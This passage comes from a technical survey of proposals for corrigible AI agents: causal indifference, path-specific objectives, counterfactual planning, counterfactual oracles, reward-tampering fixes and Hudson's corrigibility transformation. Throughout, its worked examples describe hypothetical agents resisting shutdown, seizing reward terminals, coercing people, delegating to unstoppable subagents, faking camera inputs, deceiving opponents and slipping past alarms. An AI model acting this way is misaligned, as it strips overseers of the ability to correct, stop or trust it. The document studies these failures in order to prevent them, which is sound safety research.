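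The intervention also makes the agent ignore useful evidence about whether the button will be pressed. In a comment on an earlier post of Taylor's, a reader imagined an agent that sees a coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Heads means that someone will press the button. Paperclips earn α if the button is pressed, and staples earn β if it isn't. We would like the agent to follow the coin, but if α is larger than β it always makes paperclips, because under the intervention the coin doesn't predict whether the button is pressed. Likewise, a causally indifferent robot would prepare for shutdown at all hours, but it would have no reason to prepare more carefully at 1:55 a.m., even if it were switched off every night at 2 a.m. According to the discussion, Taylor had a version that used such evidence, but it was not reflectively consistent, meaning that the agent would have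 reason to replace its own decision rule.

### Counting some paths and leaving out others

Causal indifference blocks the path from the robot's first action to the instruction. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, treat this as one case of a general method. A path-specific objective counts an action's effects along some causal paths and leaves out its effects along others. They take the underlying calculation from Pearl, who published it in 2001:

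1. Choose a default action and calculate the value that every variable would take under it.
2. Replace the default with the action under consideration, and let the change spread only along the arrows that should count.
3. Let every other arrow carry the value it would have carried under the default.
4. Calculate the resulting utility.

Let Z be the part of the world whose influence should not count. The agent chooses the action a that maximises utility with Z held at Z(ā), the value Z would have had under the default action ā. This objective uses the nested counterfactual from the definition of a control incentive. Suppose the robot's default is working and Z is the human's instruction. Working is worth 5, while blocking and provoking are each worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 because the chance of a request stays at one half, so the robot works. It has no control incentive on the instruction because the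 altered diagram has no path from its action to H.

This objective doesn't give the robot a reason to obey. If the unstoppable subagent keeps earning after a request, delegating is worth 11 and working is worth 5, and none of the difference comes from influencing the human. Causal indifference prevents delegation because it also penalizes failing to stop.

Farquhar and colleagues prefer to set the default value of Z by simulating a policy that the designers trust, which they call a policy baseline. If that is impossible, the designers can use a rule for how Z normally changes, or hold Z at its current value. In every case, the default must not depend on the action that the agent is considering.

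An earlier proposal used the agent's own behaviour. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), Taylor formalised an idea of Chris Olah's: the agent's policy determines how likely the button is to be pressed, and the policy must be the best one available with that probability held fixed. Her example has four actions:

| Action | Is the button pressed? | Utility if not pressed | Utility if pressed |
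|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

No single action passes the test. If the agent shuts down, nobody presses the button, so making 10 paperclips looks better. If it makes paperclips, someone presses the button, so shutting down looks better. The only solution is to choose between them at random with equal probability. The agent then calculates an expected utility of 5, but its real utility is always 0, because it makes paperclips only when someone presses the button and shuts down only when nobody does.

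*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* (2016) suggested using a separate default distribution over actions instead. A commenter later pointed out that such an agent could still gain by entering a lottery and having the button pressed if it lost, because the formula conditions on whether the button was pressed. Changing the source of the probabilities doesn't remove the incentive to rig the button unless the agent also stops conditioning on the press.

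These effects are also hard to measure. Beyond one time step, experiments generally can't determine them, because some variables lie on both a path that counts and a path that doesn't. The calculation needs such a variable's value under the new action for one path and its value under the default for the other, in the same case, but a real trial provides only one of them. Designers who have a simulator can run both actions with the same random inputs and combine the results. Without one, they need further assumptions.

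### Ignoring something and preserving it

Farquhar and colleagues intend their method for what they call delicate state, a part of the world that is both subtle and manipulable, such as a person's political beliefs. State is subtle if designers can't easily write down a reward for it, and manipulable if deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. Writing a reward may be difficult because there is no proper ranking of the possible values, or because designers don't trust themselves to write one. The agent might also be able to alter the mechanism that enforces the reward. In other cases, the law might forbid such a reward, as with an asset's market price, or designers may want to keep roles separate, as when a judge applies the law without considering the political consequences.

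Removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, so that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is both delicate and stable to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. A shutdown instruction is certainly delicate, because the human can be misled and we want her to give the right instruction rather than a particular one. It is less clearly stable, as the skipped fault reports show.

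An agent that ignores the delicate state does not try to preserve it. In Farquhar and colleagues' example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 and the short way earns 10. A person is standing on the short path, but the agent can barge them into the river. An ordinary agent does this and takes the short way. An agent that evaluates its plans with the person's position fixed as "on the path" sees no benefit in barging, so it goes the long way.

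If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making the agent act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes barged by accident and then used the cleared path. Its average reward rose to 1.43. With a penalty of 11 for each barge, its score was 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent. An agent designed to preserve the person's position would have a reason to stop them from walking away. The ignoring agent leaves them free to move, but it also has no reason to help them out of the water.

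Farquhar and colleagues' second experiment used a simulated recommendation system from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who clicked on a recommendation became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in the topics the system showed them. The system learned from clicks, and every ten steps copies of the best-performing versions replaced the worst. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate, but left the system free to make users more likely to return.

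The researchers removed the effect of changed preferences from the score that decided which versions of the system were kept. All three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time. The policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Preferences still drifted, though, and did so somewhat even when the system chose articles at random. Preferences are not stable in this simulation, because showing someone an article changes what they like, whatever the reason for showing it.

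### Effects that the agent cannot tell apart

A comment on Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman's critique, *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), gives a case in which ignoring changed opinions works well. A site offers a reader five posts in turn, and she leaves as soon as she declines one. She clicks on a post about cats half the time. She clicks on a first post about pandas only 40% of the time, but reading it makes her so fond of pandas that she clicks on every later one. Five panda posts therefore get 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts get about 0.97. If the system calculates clicks using her original opinion, the panda posts are worth only about 0.66, so it shows cats.

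Armstrong and Gorman describe a harder case. A game company chooses a new player's first opponent, who will beat her with either a longsword or an expensive, flashy mace. The weapons are equally good. Losing to the mace makes her overrate it and teaches her how to use it, so she buys one. To remove the incentive to mislead her, the company tells its system to predict what she would buy if she had gained the new knowledge without changing her opinion of the weapons.

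The system has never observed a player in that condition, because opinion and knowledge always change together. If it infers that the changed opinion caused the purchase, the method works. If it infers that the new knowledge did, it still predicts that she will buy the mace and still chooses the mace-wielding opponent. Both models fit the data equally well. Even a large dataset might include the missing combination only through unusual people, such as an artist who doesn't overrate the mace but buys it for its looks, and the system would then treat every player as if they behaved like the artist.

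The causal-diagram researchers replied that they had adopted the term "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish it from control as a side effect. Armstrong's group answered that the problem was more dangerous than an ordinary side effect, because the system could learn to act just as if it were manipulating the player on purpose.

A robot that learns from experience could have the same difficulty. If people always ask for shutdown after noticing a fault, its records contain no case in which someone noticed a fault and made no request, so it can't use them to separate the effects of the two. Taylor's die would supply such cases if someone built it, but the shutdown button would then occasionally fail by design.

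### Deception

Preventing deception is an obvious use for path-specific objectives, because a deceiver benefits from the effect of its actions on someone else's beliefs. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested the method on two small games, using a causal definition of deception from *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues). Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T has a false belief in the proposition, and S does not believe it. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. The definition therefore depends on behaviour and doesn't require access to anyone's thoughts.

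In the first game, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S defends or retreats, and T, who sees only this choice, decides whether to attack. S gets 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. T wants to attack only a weak opponent, so it attacks only if S retreats. Always defending gives S an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9, while the honest policy of doing what suits its type gives it 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Without any safeguard, S therefore learns to deceive T by defending even when weak. When Sahbane and colleagues removed the arrow from S's choice to T's decision during training, S could increase its reward only by doing what suited its type, so it learned the honest policy.

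In the second game, S knows a number from 0 to 2 and sends a report to T, who bets on the number. S earns a reward when T bets correctly, but 10% of the time it would earn more if T bet on the next number instead. S can earn a reward only by influencing T, so removing the arrow takes away its reason to tell the truth as well as its reason to lie, and S learns nothing.

Sahbane and colleagues propose shielding as an alternative. Their algorithm starts from a policy known to be safe, checks each higher-scoring policy for deception, and adopts only those that pass. It found the best honest policy in both games. The check covers every possible situation, which is feasible in a game this small but might not be in a realistic one. The algorithm also requires a safe policy to start from. The games last a single step, T's policy is fixed, and the best policies are easy to work out by hand, so the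 experiments demonstrate the idea but provide little evidence about larger systems.

Applying the definition to a language model requires evidence about why it produced a false statement. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the program announces that it will trade and conceal the fact. But it does not select the lie for its effect on the listener, so it lacks the intention that Ward and Everitt's definition requires.

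Shkolnikov's test compares lies that would benefit a model with lies that wouldn't. A model that has made an illicit trade can protect its gains by denying it, but a model that hasn't traded gains nothing by falsely confessing. If the model prefers the useful lie, that is evidence that the benefit of misleading someone affects its output. The test uses the scores that the model gives to possible answers, because random selection can produce a false answer even when the true one scores higher. In guessing-game and stock-trading experiments on two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found some behaviour that looked deceptive but didn't involve the proposed mechanism. Other interventions gave evidence that changing what the recipient knows can change a model's preference for a deceptive answer, which is the kind of influence that a path-specific objective would have to exclude.

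## Agents that plan in a deliberately altered model of the world

Causal indifference fixes one variable, the instruction, whenever the agent scores a plan. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, goes further and lets designers redraw any part of the model in which the agent plans. The agent finds the best action in this altered model and then takes the same action in the real world. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical machine that matches or exceeds people at general problem solving.)

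### Two diagrams for one agent

Holtman's first diagram, the learning world, shows the agent in its actual surroundings. At each step the agent acts, the surroundings change, and the agent adds the old state, its action and the new state to a record. A learning system uses this record to build a prediction function, L, which gives the probability of each next state for any current state and action.

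The second diagram shows the planning world. It starts from the present state, uses L to predict what follows each action, and attaches a reward to every step. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected reward in the planning world and takes that policy's first action in the real world. At the next step, it builds a new planning world from its new state.

An ordinary agent's planning world is the best forecast its learning system can produce. The designers of a counterfactual planner make its planning world inaccurate on purpose. In the simplest case, the agent runs indefinitely but its planning world ends after N steps. The agent never acts for the sake of rewards beyond those steps, so its overseers have fewer long-term schemes to watch for, and a mistaken reward for events in the far future does no immediate harm.

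### A stop button that the plan leaves out

Holtman adds a stop button by giving the agent in the learning world a mode, which is either "go" or "stop". Pressing the button permanently switches the mode to "stop", after which the agent's program outputs "do nothing" regardless of the plan. The planning world has no such mode, so people there can still press the button, and the agent can predict that they will, but a press does not affect what the agent can do next.

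Suppose a request to our robot changes its mode instead of cutting its power. The robot plans as if it will always continue, so it gains nothing by meddling and does its work. The rigged button gives it no advantage either, because in the planning world it collects its reward in both the good state and the bad one. But the robot still delegates to the slightly more productive subagent that nobody can stop, because stopping is never necessary in the planning world.

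Here the robot can know all about the button, because that knowledge doesn't change the value of any plan. If the button were hidden instead, a curious robot might eventually find it and start to guard it.

The stop has to happen inside the robot's own program. If a human pulls the plug instead, the motors stop responding, and the learning system records this as a fact about the robot's surroundings. The planning world then includes that fact, and blocking the shutdown becomes the robot's best choice again. A learning error can have a similar effect. If the robot wrongly predicts that pressing the button will blow up its factory, it has a reason to keep people from pressing it.

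Holtman distinguishes the agent in the planning world, which maximises the reward, from the real robot, which carries out a policy. This is his reply to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent robot will want to remove the button because it stands in the way of the robot's reward. The real robot could still be called perfectly rational if we invented a reward function that equals 1 whenever it does what the policy prescribes. The reply shows that intelligence alone doesn't create an incentive to remove the button, but whether the policy is safe still depends on what else the planning world contains.

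### Changing the goal while the agent runs

People may want to correct an agent's goal without switching the agent off. In one of Holtman's examples, the owners want an agent to make people happy but can't define happiness, so they reward the agent for the number of people smiling. When the agent finds that drugs make people smile, the owners use an input terminal to send it a new reward function that excludes smiles produced by drugs.

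An ordinary agent that scores each step with whatever function the terminal supplies at that step has a strong reason to seize the terminal. Suppose it can either make 10 paperclips, for a reward of 10, or spend the step typing in a function that gives a reward of 10^10000 whatever happens. Typing in the function yields nothing now but 10^10000 at the next step, so the agent would fight for the terminal even if it had only a 1% chance of winning.

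Holtman removes the incentive by rerouting arrows in the diagram of the planning world, so that the function the terminal currently supplies also scores every later step. The agent would then lose 10 paperclips by typing in the huge function and gain nothing. He built an agent with the same behaviour in an earlier paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), using a balancing term in the reward, but he considers the redrawn diagram much easier to interpret.

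The same idea appears in work on reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls it current reward function optimisation and traces it to a 2007 proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber. At time k, the agent simulates the future and judges every later state with the reward function it has then. It replaces the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) with the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), where S is the state of the world and Θ is the settings of the reward function.

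This removes the reason to install a more generous function, but whether the agent resists correction still depends on how it predicts its own later actions. Suppose that the human in the robot example may give the robot a new reward function for a different task, instead of asking it to stop. The probability of this is again 0.5 if the robot works, 0.1 if it blocks and 0.9 if it provokes. The old function gives a reward of 10 for the old task, or 9 after meddling, and nothing for the new task. The new function gives 20 for the new task, or 19 after meddling.

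| How the robot plans | Work | Block | Provoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses whichever function will be in force | 15 | 10 | 18 |
| Uses today's function, foresees that it will switch tasks | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| Uses today's function, assumes it will keep to the old task | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The first robot provokes the change because the new function gives more reward. The second judges everything by the old function and predicts that after a change it will do something that function counts as worthless, so it blocks the change. The third also uses the old function but plans as if it will continue the old task whatever the human does, so it expects to lose nothing from a change and does its task.

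Everitt and colleagues compare three agents in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the agent passes by, and two tiles let the agent change the reward function itself. An ordinary optimal agent uses the tiles to make both objects rewarding and collects both. An agent that plans with its current reward function and foresees the correction avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores possible changes to the function neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, so the user corrects it and it ends up gathering diamonds.

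In the diagram for the agent that foresees the change, a path runs from its first action to the next reward function, then to its next action, and then to states that are scored by the current reward function. Planning as if the current function will also determine later actions removes the arrow from the next reward function to the next action. Holtman's rerouting does the same, since he also removes the arrows from later terminal signals to later actions.

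The proof that the ignoring agent has no incentive to influence its reward function assumes that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward depends on the state of the world, not on which function is installed. The first assumption can fail if other people can read the function, because the agent might then rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. Another drawback is that an agent that ignores changes has no incentive to protect its reward function from accidents. An agent that foresees changes will protect the function from accidents, but also from its users. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two designs depends on whether protection from accidents or freedom to make corrections matters more.

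### Wasted work

An agent that ignores coming changes can undo its own work. In the grid world, it may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, receive the correction, and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. It cannot plan for this because, in the model it plans with, the correction never changes what it will do.

The waste can be predictable. Suppose the robot can spend 3 points on a tool that adds 5 to its reward for the old task and is useless for the new one. In its planning world the tool has a net value of 2 points, so the robot buys it. If there is an even chance that the task will change, the tool's expected net value by the old function is 0.5 × 5 − 3 = −0.5. The robot would still buy the tool even if it predicted that the task was almost certain to change. Agents that learn from being interrupted had the same problem with the nightly shutdown at 2 a.m.

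An agent can plan for corrections without trying to steer them by pursuing the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. In the grid world, such a policy might be to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected its reward function to reward diamonds, so it gathers diamonds from the start. Its actual behaviour can't change what the user would have done in the imagined case.

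Everitt and colleagues note that an agent using this method may ignore a real correction if people wouldn't have made it under the harmless policy. That could matter a great deal, because people often correct an agent because of something it did. The agent may also want more information about the imagined case, which is usually welcome but could lead it to interrogate the user by force. As a compromise, they suggest an agent that learns its goal this way but ignores the possibility that people will replace the learning method itself. If the method goes wrong, people can switch it to one that always returns the current function.

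### Incentives that survive in the planning world

Holtman distinguishes direct incentives, which his rerouting removes, from indirect ones, which can remain. The agent with the input terminal is indifferent to the terminal's future signal, but if it makes paperclips, it can still have an incentive to dismantle the terminal for scrap and spare parts. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping a supply of parts that is easier to obtain closer by.

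Coercion is harder to prevent. An agent rewarded for making paperclips might consider threatening to kill people unless they help. The threat works better if the agent has first blocked access to the stop button, presumably because people who think they can still stop the agent have less reason to give in. This gives the agent a reason to control the button, even though pressing it wouldn't stop the agent in the planning world. That reason disappears if the overseers would always reach the button first, but someone has to make sure that they would.

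A second safeguard stops the agent when its planning world promises too much reward. Holtman treats this expected reward as a measure of the agent's power and sets a limit on it. A plan for successful coercion may exceed the limit and stop the agent before it takes the first step. However, the limit has to be above what honest work earns, so a modestly profitable plan could pass under it. Holtman acknowledges that in this unlucky case the agent has become unsafe. (A third safeguard stops the agent after a fixed time, in case the people overseeing it can no longer act.)

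The people in the planning world can also react to the alteration. Holtman describes simulations in which people discover that their terminal doesn't work and physically attack the agent. Taylor found the same difficulty with humans who turn to bombs when they can't push the button. These imagined reactions can give the real agent a reason to act against people who have a working terminal and no intention of attacking.

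Designers could alter the planning world further to discourage a fight, for example by giving the people in it powerful weapons or allies they don't really have. Holtman warns that this could make the agent with the input terminal more dangerous, since those same people may attack it. He finds it easier to combine that agent with the opposite change, deleting some of the weapons people really have so that the agent doesn't prepare for them. The emergency stop is in effect already one of these deleted weapons.

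Subagents remain a problem even with the limit on expected reward. The limit covers the agent and its subagents together, so it may stop the agent before it finishes building a subagent. But if the total passes the limit only after the subagent has started, the safeguard stops the main agent and leaves the subagent running. Holtman regards the general problem as unsolved. As the robot's preference for delegating shows, an agent that plans in a world without a stop mode has no reason to put one in anything it builds.

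### Tampering with what the reward function observes

Protecting the reward function is not enough if the agent can give it false information. In another version of the grid world, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, which increases its reward if the reward function counts the diamonds in the image. Everitt and colleagues call this input tampering.

One solution, which they take from Bill Hibbard, is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the image. An agent that remembers taping pictures to its lens doesn't believe it has collected more diamonds. But the reward function must read those beliefs correctly, and the agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether it has done the task. Further training may also change how the agent encodes its beliefs, which raises the earlier choice again. An agent that foresees such a change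 may protect its present encoding, while one that ignores it has no reason to.

Holtman considers an agent whose reward comes from a paperclip counter and tries to make the expected penalty for tampering larger than the possible gain. Capping the reward for each step limits the total gain from tampering to B. Alarm sensors monitor the counter and the agent's computer, and the agent receives a penalty of 200B if they detect a breach. Even if a plan has a 99% chance of avoiding the alarms, the expected penalty is 0.01 × 200B = 2B, twice the most the agent could gain.

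Very large penalties give the agent a new incentive to divert resources to defending the guarded zones, which could endanger bystanders. Holtman instead proposes a decoy button that gives a larger reward than B and sits behind an alarm with a smaller penalty. If the agent discovers an easy way past the alarms, it will use it on the decoy first. Pressing the decoy stops the real agent, but the agent has no reason to avoid it because the planning world omits that consequence. The trap works because the agent cannot plan for something that will certainly happen to it. The same inability was a fault when it led the robot to buy a useless tool.

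### Forecasts for a world in which nobody reads them

In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. Its answers can still affect the world, and *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes, as a worst case, that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle. The paper's counterfactual oracle gains nothing by giving that answer, because it earns a reward only if nobody reads what it wrote.

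After the oracle answers, a random event, which they call an erasure, occurs with some small probability.

1. If there is an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
2. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward for accuracy is a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected score to a forecast equal to the expected outcome. One example is −(F − o)², where F is the outcome and o the forecast. Because the oracle is scored only when its forecast is erased, its best forecast is E[F | erasure], the expected outcome in a world where nobody has read the forecast. A random device decides whether to erase it, so the erasure is not evidence about anything except its own effects, and conditioning on it gives the same result as intervening. The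 oracle therefore avoids the fault of the rigged button.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on forecasts of company profits. If nobody reads the forecast, a company earns some base profit. If investors do read it, the company earns 70% of the base profit plus 60% of the forecast. Take a company with a base profit of 6:

- If the forecast is 6 and investors read it, the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.
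- If the forecast is 10.5 and investors read it, the profit is 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5.

An ordinary oracle, rewarded for predicting what actually happens, would announce 10.5 and get a perfect score, but the forecast would be correct only because the oracle made it. The counterfactual oracle announces 6, which is what the company would have earned without the forecast. In the experiment, a small neural network learned to give such forecasts, and its error on erased forecasts fell to zero. The forecasts that people read were still off by 1.8 in this example and by 30% of the base profit in general.

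This error is acceptable if the questioner knows what the forecast refers to. It is even useful for warnings, because we want to hear about the disaster that would happen if nobody acted, so that we can prevent it. Everitt and colleagues draw the design as a twin network with two copies of the world. People read the answer in one copy but not in the other, and only the copy where they don't read it determines the reward.

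The arrangement restricts what people can ask. To learn whether a treatment works, they must test it after an erasure, without having read the answer, or the automatic system cannot score the answer. That system must also be impossible to manipulate. If people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first will predict a world in which they read the second one's answer, so Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking again. Coordination between copies of an oracle is a further danger.

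Holtman moves the erasures into the planning world, where people always see a blank screen, so the oracle never has to withhold a real answer. The learning system must then predict how people behave after seeing a blank screen, though its records contain no such case. It could use occasions when people received an answer to a different question, since that told them as little about this one as a blank screen would. Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures provide direct evidence of how people respond to a blank screen, but some answers are lost.

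### Finding the variable to alter

A learned model may have no identifiable part that represents "I get switched off". It might represent the idea in several unconnected ways, or reconstruct it after the designers delete it. Holtman's design doesn't require anyone to find that representation, because the designers specify the overall structure of the planning world by hand, including the rule that pressing the stop button leaves the agent free to act. The learning system supplies only L, the prediction of how the surroundings respond to actions.

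This answer works if L responds to the actions in the plan. Holtman points out that a learning system could fit its record perfectly with a prediction function that ignores them. For instance, the agent might read its own design documents, build a model of its own computer, and predict what the body will do from that model instead of from the action under consideration. If the modelled computer also stops when someone presses the button, the planning world includes the stop again. Random actions help to expose such functions because they break the link between what the modelled computer would do and what the body actually did. A preference for simpler functions also helps. Neither is guaranteed to work in a complicated environment, where nobody can test every combination of state and action.

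Designers must again find the right variable when they want to alter something in the agent's surroundings, such as a person's intentions. *Stop button*, a proposal for a causal solution to the shutdown problem, requires a model modular enough for designers to identify the variable for "human wants to press the button". Holtman's idea of arming the people in the planning world also requires a model that its designers can read and edit. Holtman's own stop button doesn't require such a model, because the variable it leaves out belongs to the agent's own program.

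Holtman claims only to lower the risk. Learning errors, random exploratory actions and overlooked incentives can each make a safeguard fail, and no technique reduces their probability to zero. He therefore recommends several redundant safeguards, so that a disaster would require all of them to fail at once.

### Pearl's counterfactuals as a design tool

Holtman builds on Pearl's mathematics but defines it from scratch, without Pearl's notation for interventions. He thinks AGI researchers had become too doubtful of counterfactuals because philosophers dispute whether Pearl's causal models are a sound way to learn from statistics. He thinks the dispute doesn't affect his use of counterfactuals, because he treats a diagram as a specification rather than a theory. For example, suppose a model of a dice game gives the score as the sum of two dice, and someone throws two ones and records a 12.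 This would refute the model if it were a theory of the game, but if the model specifies the rules, the player has made a mistake.

The 2015 paper on corrigibility suggested counterfactual reasoning, but according to Holtman, much of the later discussion on alignment forums did not engage with Pearl directly. Several writers tried to define counterfactuals in other ways, often starting from Bayesian updating. He suggested this was because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which helped produce the 2015 paper, preferred to look for breakthroughs where mainstream researchers weren't looking, and because Pearl wrote mainly for statisticians.

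Much of that discussion concerned agents that become confused when they reason about themselves. Holtman's solution, in all his designs, is to leave the agent's model of its own decision-making out of the planning world. He accepts that the resulting decision rule is deliberately flawed, since it makes the agent ignore facts about its situation. The designer can leave such a model out of the diagram, but a learning system that reads the agent's design documents may still put one into L.

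## Rewarding actions as if corrections could be refused

Holtman's planner is indifferent to its stop button because its planning world leaves out what the button does. An agent with a complete and accurate model could be just as indifferent if it were free to ignore the button. Rubi Hudson builds on this idea in *Corrigibility Transformation*, published in October 2025 and revised in 2026. The agent can refuse any correction without penalty, but its reward gives it no reason to refuse. A less formal account, *defining corrigible and useful goals* (Hudson, 2025), turns the shutdown button into a "Please Shut Down" button.

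The method covers every change to an agent's goal. Hudson treats shutdown as one such change, in which the agent replaces its current goal with the goal of stopping.

### Building the reward

A goal here consists of a reward function and a discount factor, which sets how much weight later rewards get. Hudson transforms the goal in four steps.

1. Set the discount factor to 0, so that the agent cares only about the reward for its current action. Make that reward equal to Q, the total that the original goal predicts will follow from the action.
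2. Let the agent refuse updates for free. Each action a now comes in two versions: a₀, which refuses any update that arrives, and a₁, which accepts it.
3. Give a₁ the same reward as a₀.
4. Add a small bonus, δ, for accepting.

The resulting reward in state s is

R(s, a₀) = Q(s, a₀) and R(s, a₁) = Q(s, a₀) + δ.

The first step alone doesn't change what the robot does. It still blocks, because it immediately gets 8.1 for blocking and only 5 for working. Being able to refuse without penalty makes blocking pointless, because a robot that works and refuses is certain to get 10, while one that blocks and refuses loses a point preventing a request it could have ignored. The robot's only remaining way to resist is to refuse the request. The last two steps remove the advantage of refusing and then make accepting the better choice.

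| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Work, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Work, accept | 5 | 10 + δ |
| Block, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Block, accept | 8.1 | 9 + δ |
| Provoke, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Provoke, accept | 0.9 | 9 + δ |

The robot scores highest by working and accepting requests to stop, however small the bonus δ is. It gets δ for being willing to stop, whether or not anyone asks, so it gains nothing by provoking a request. A fixed reward for shutting down had to be between 7.75 and 10.25 to produce the same behaviour.

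Rewarding a short-sighted agent for long-range forecasts lets it choose actions that pay off later without giving it a reason to avoid being stopped. Suppose instead that the robot gets a similar task tomorrow if nobody has stopped it, and that it adds up the rewards from both days. Working and accepting today is worth (10 + δ) + 0.5 × (10 + δ) = 15 + 1.5δ. Blocking and accepting is worth (9 + δ) + 0.9 × (10 + δ) = 18 + 1.9δ, which is always more, because blocking makes the robot more likely to be there to collect tomorrow's reward.

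Sometimes an update would serve the original goal, for instance by making the agent more capable. In that case, Hudson uses the larger of Q(s, a₀) and Q(s, a₁).

### Supposing a refusal

Utility indifference also gave scores of 10, 9 and 9, but by conditioning on there being no request. Hudson's forecast supposes that the agent refuses, and keeps the actual probability of a request. The two methods therefore differ on the rigged button. A robot that rigs the button and refuses to stop continues even when the hidden state is bad, so rigging scores 4 and leaving the button alone scores 5, as under causal indifference. The transformed robot also turns down the bet on the button that a utility-indifferent agent accepts, in which it could win 1 or lose 1,000.

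The forecast still describes a future that won't happen, since the robot is going to accept. The robot will therefore lose a new version of Taylor's bet, which a causally indifferent robot was also certain to lose. In this version, the robot stakes 0.1 on a bet that pays 1 if a human asks it to stop and it carries on. On the assumption that the robot would refuse, the bet looks worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the robot takes it, accepts any request that comes and always loses its stake. For the same reason, it would buy an expensive tool for a task that its owners are about to cancel.

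Hudson stresses that nobody is deceiving the agent, which can know exactly what will happen and really could refuse. The calculation assumes that the agent judges an action by intervening on it, as causal decision theory prescribes. Hudson considers this assumption one of the method's two biggest theoretical limits and doesn't know of a robust way to train an agent to judge actions this way.

### The definition and the main theorem

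*Corrigibility Transformation* defines a goal as corrigible if the agent's best actions in every situation would stay the same if updates sent through designated channels stopped working, in all situations or only some. An ordinary maximiser fails this test because it blocks shutdown requests when they work but would just do its task if they didn't. A robot that gets a reward of 12 for shutting down also fails, because it provokes shutdown requests but wouldn't if they didn't work.

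The main theorem applies to "basic" goals, whose reward doesn't depend on which goal the agent has. The transformation turns any basic goal into a corrigible one. A second condition is that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal, apart from the chance that an update leaves the goal unchanged. If this also holds, then until someone sends an update, an agent with the new goal does as well by the original goal's standard as an agent pursuing the original directly.

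The second condition fails if people treat an agent differently once they know its goals. Hudson expects such failures to help, because people will probably cooperate more readily with an agent that accepts correction. The transformation can also save effort, since the transformed robot earns 10 when no request comes, while the ordinary robot that blocks earns 9.

The paper also proves that no other goal that is corrigible by Hudson's definition does better by the original goal's standard, if the comparison ignores the effects of updates. The proof doesn't rule out better designs that meet a weaker definition, which Hudson says may be enough for some purposes.

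Two more results depend on the timing of the reward, which arrives after the agent has chosen an action and before it carries the action out:

- People can override the action halfway through, which matters if a dangerous action is already in progress. The agent has no reason to prevent this, because it already has its reward.
- The agent can't gain by rewriting its goal or the process that evaluates it, because the change would come too late. This holds even if training has gone wrong and the agent values the reward itself instead of what the reward was meant to measure.

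Hudson proves that when the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, a goal can have either property only if its reward doesn't depend on what actually happens. The transformed robot meets that requirement because its reward depends on a forecast. The result on tampering doesn't cover false inputs, such as pictures of diamonds taped to a camera. Hudson responds that people can update a corrigible agent that tries this, though they would have to notice the attempt first.

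### Why subagents need a penalty

Suppose the robot can also delegate to a subagent that nobody can stop and that does the task for a reward of 11. Delegating and accepting scores 11 + δ, which is more than the 10 + δ for working, so the transformed robot delegates, though it is still willing to be stopped itself.

Hudson's extension also lets the agent refuse updates to its subagents and to any agents that they create. An update to one of them needs the approval of every agent above it that is still active. Suppose the robot could build a stoppable subagent instead, and the stopping mechanism lowers the reward by half a point, to 10.5. If humans would stop this subagent half the time, it is worth only 5.25 under the original goal. When the robot can refuse the stop without penalty, the forecast is the full 10.5, so the subagent is worth building and the robot has no reason to protect it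 from correction.

But 10.5 is still less than 11, because the free refusal removes the advantage of being unstoppable and not the 0.5 lost to the stopping mechanism. The extension therefore also penalises creating any agent that doesn't pass corrigibility on. A penalty just above 0.5 would be enough here, but Hudson's theorem requires one larger than the range of values that the original goal gives to actions, which is 11 − 0.9 = 10.1. The performance guarantee also changes, since it now compares the agent with one whose goal already includes the penalty.

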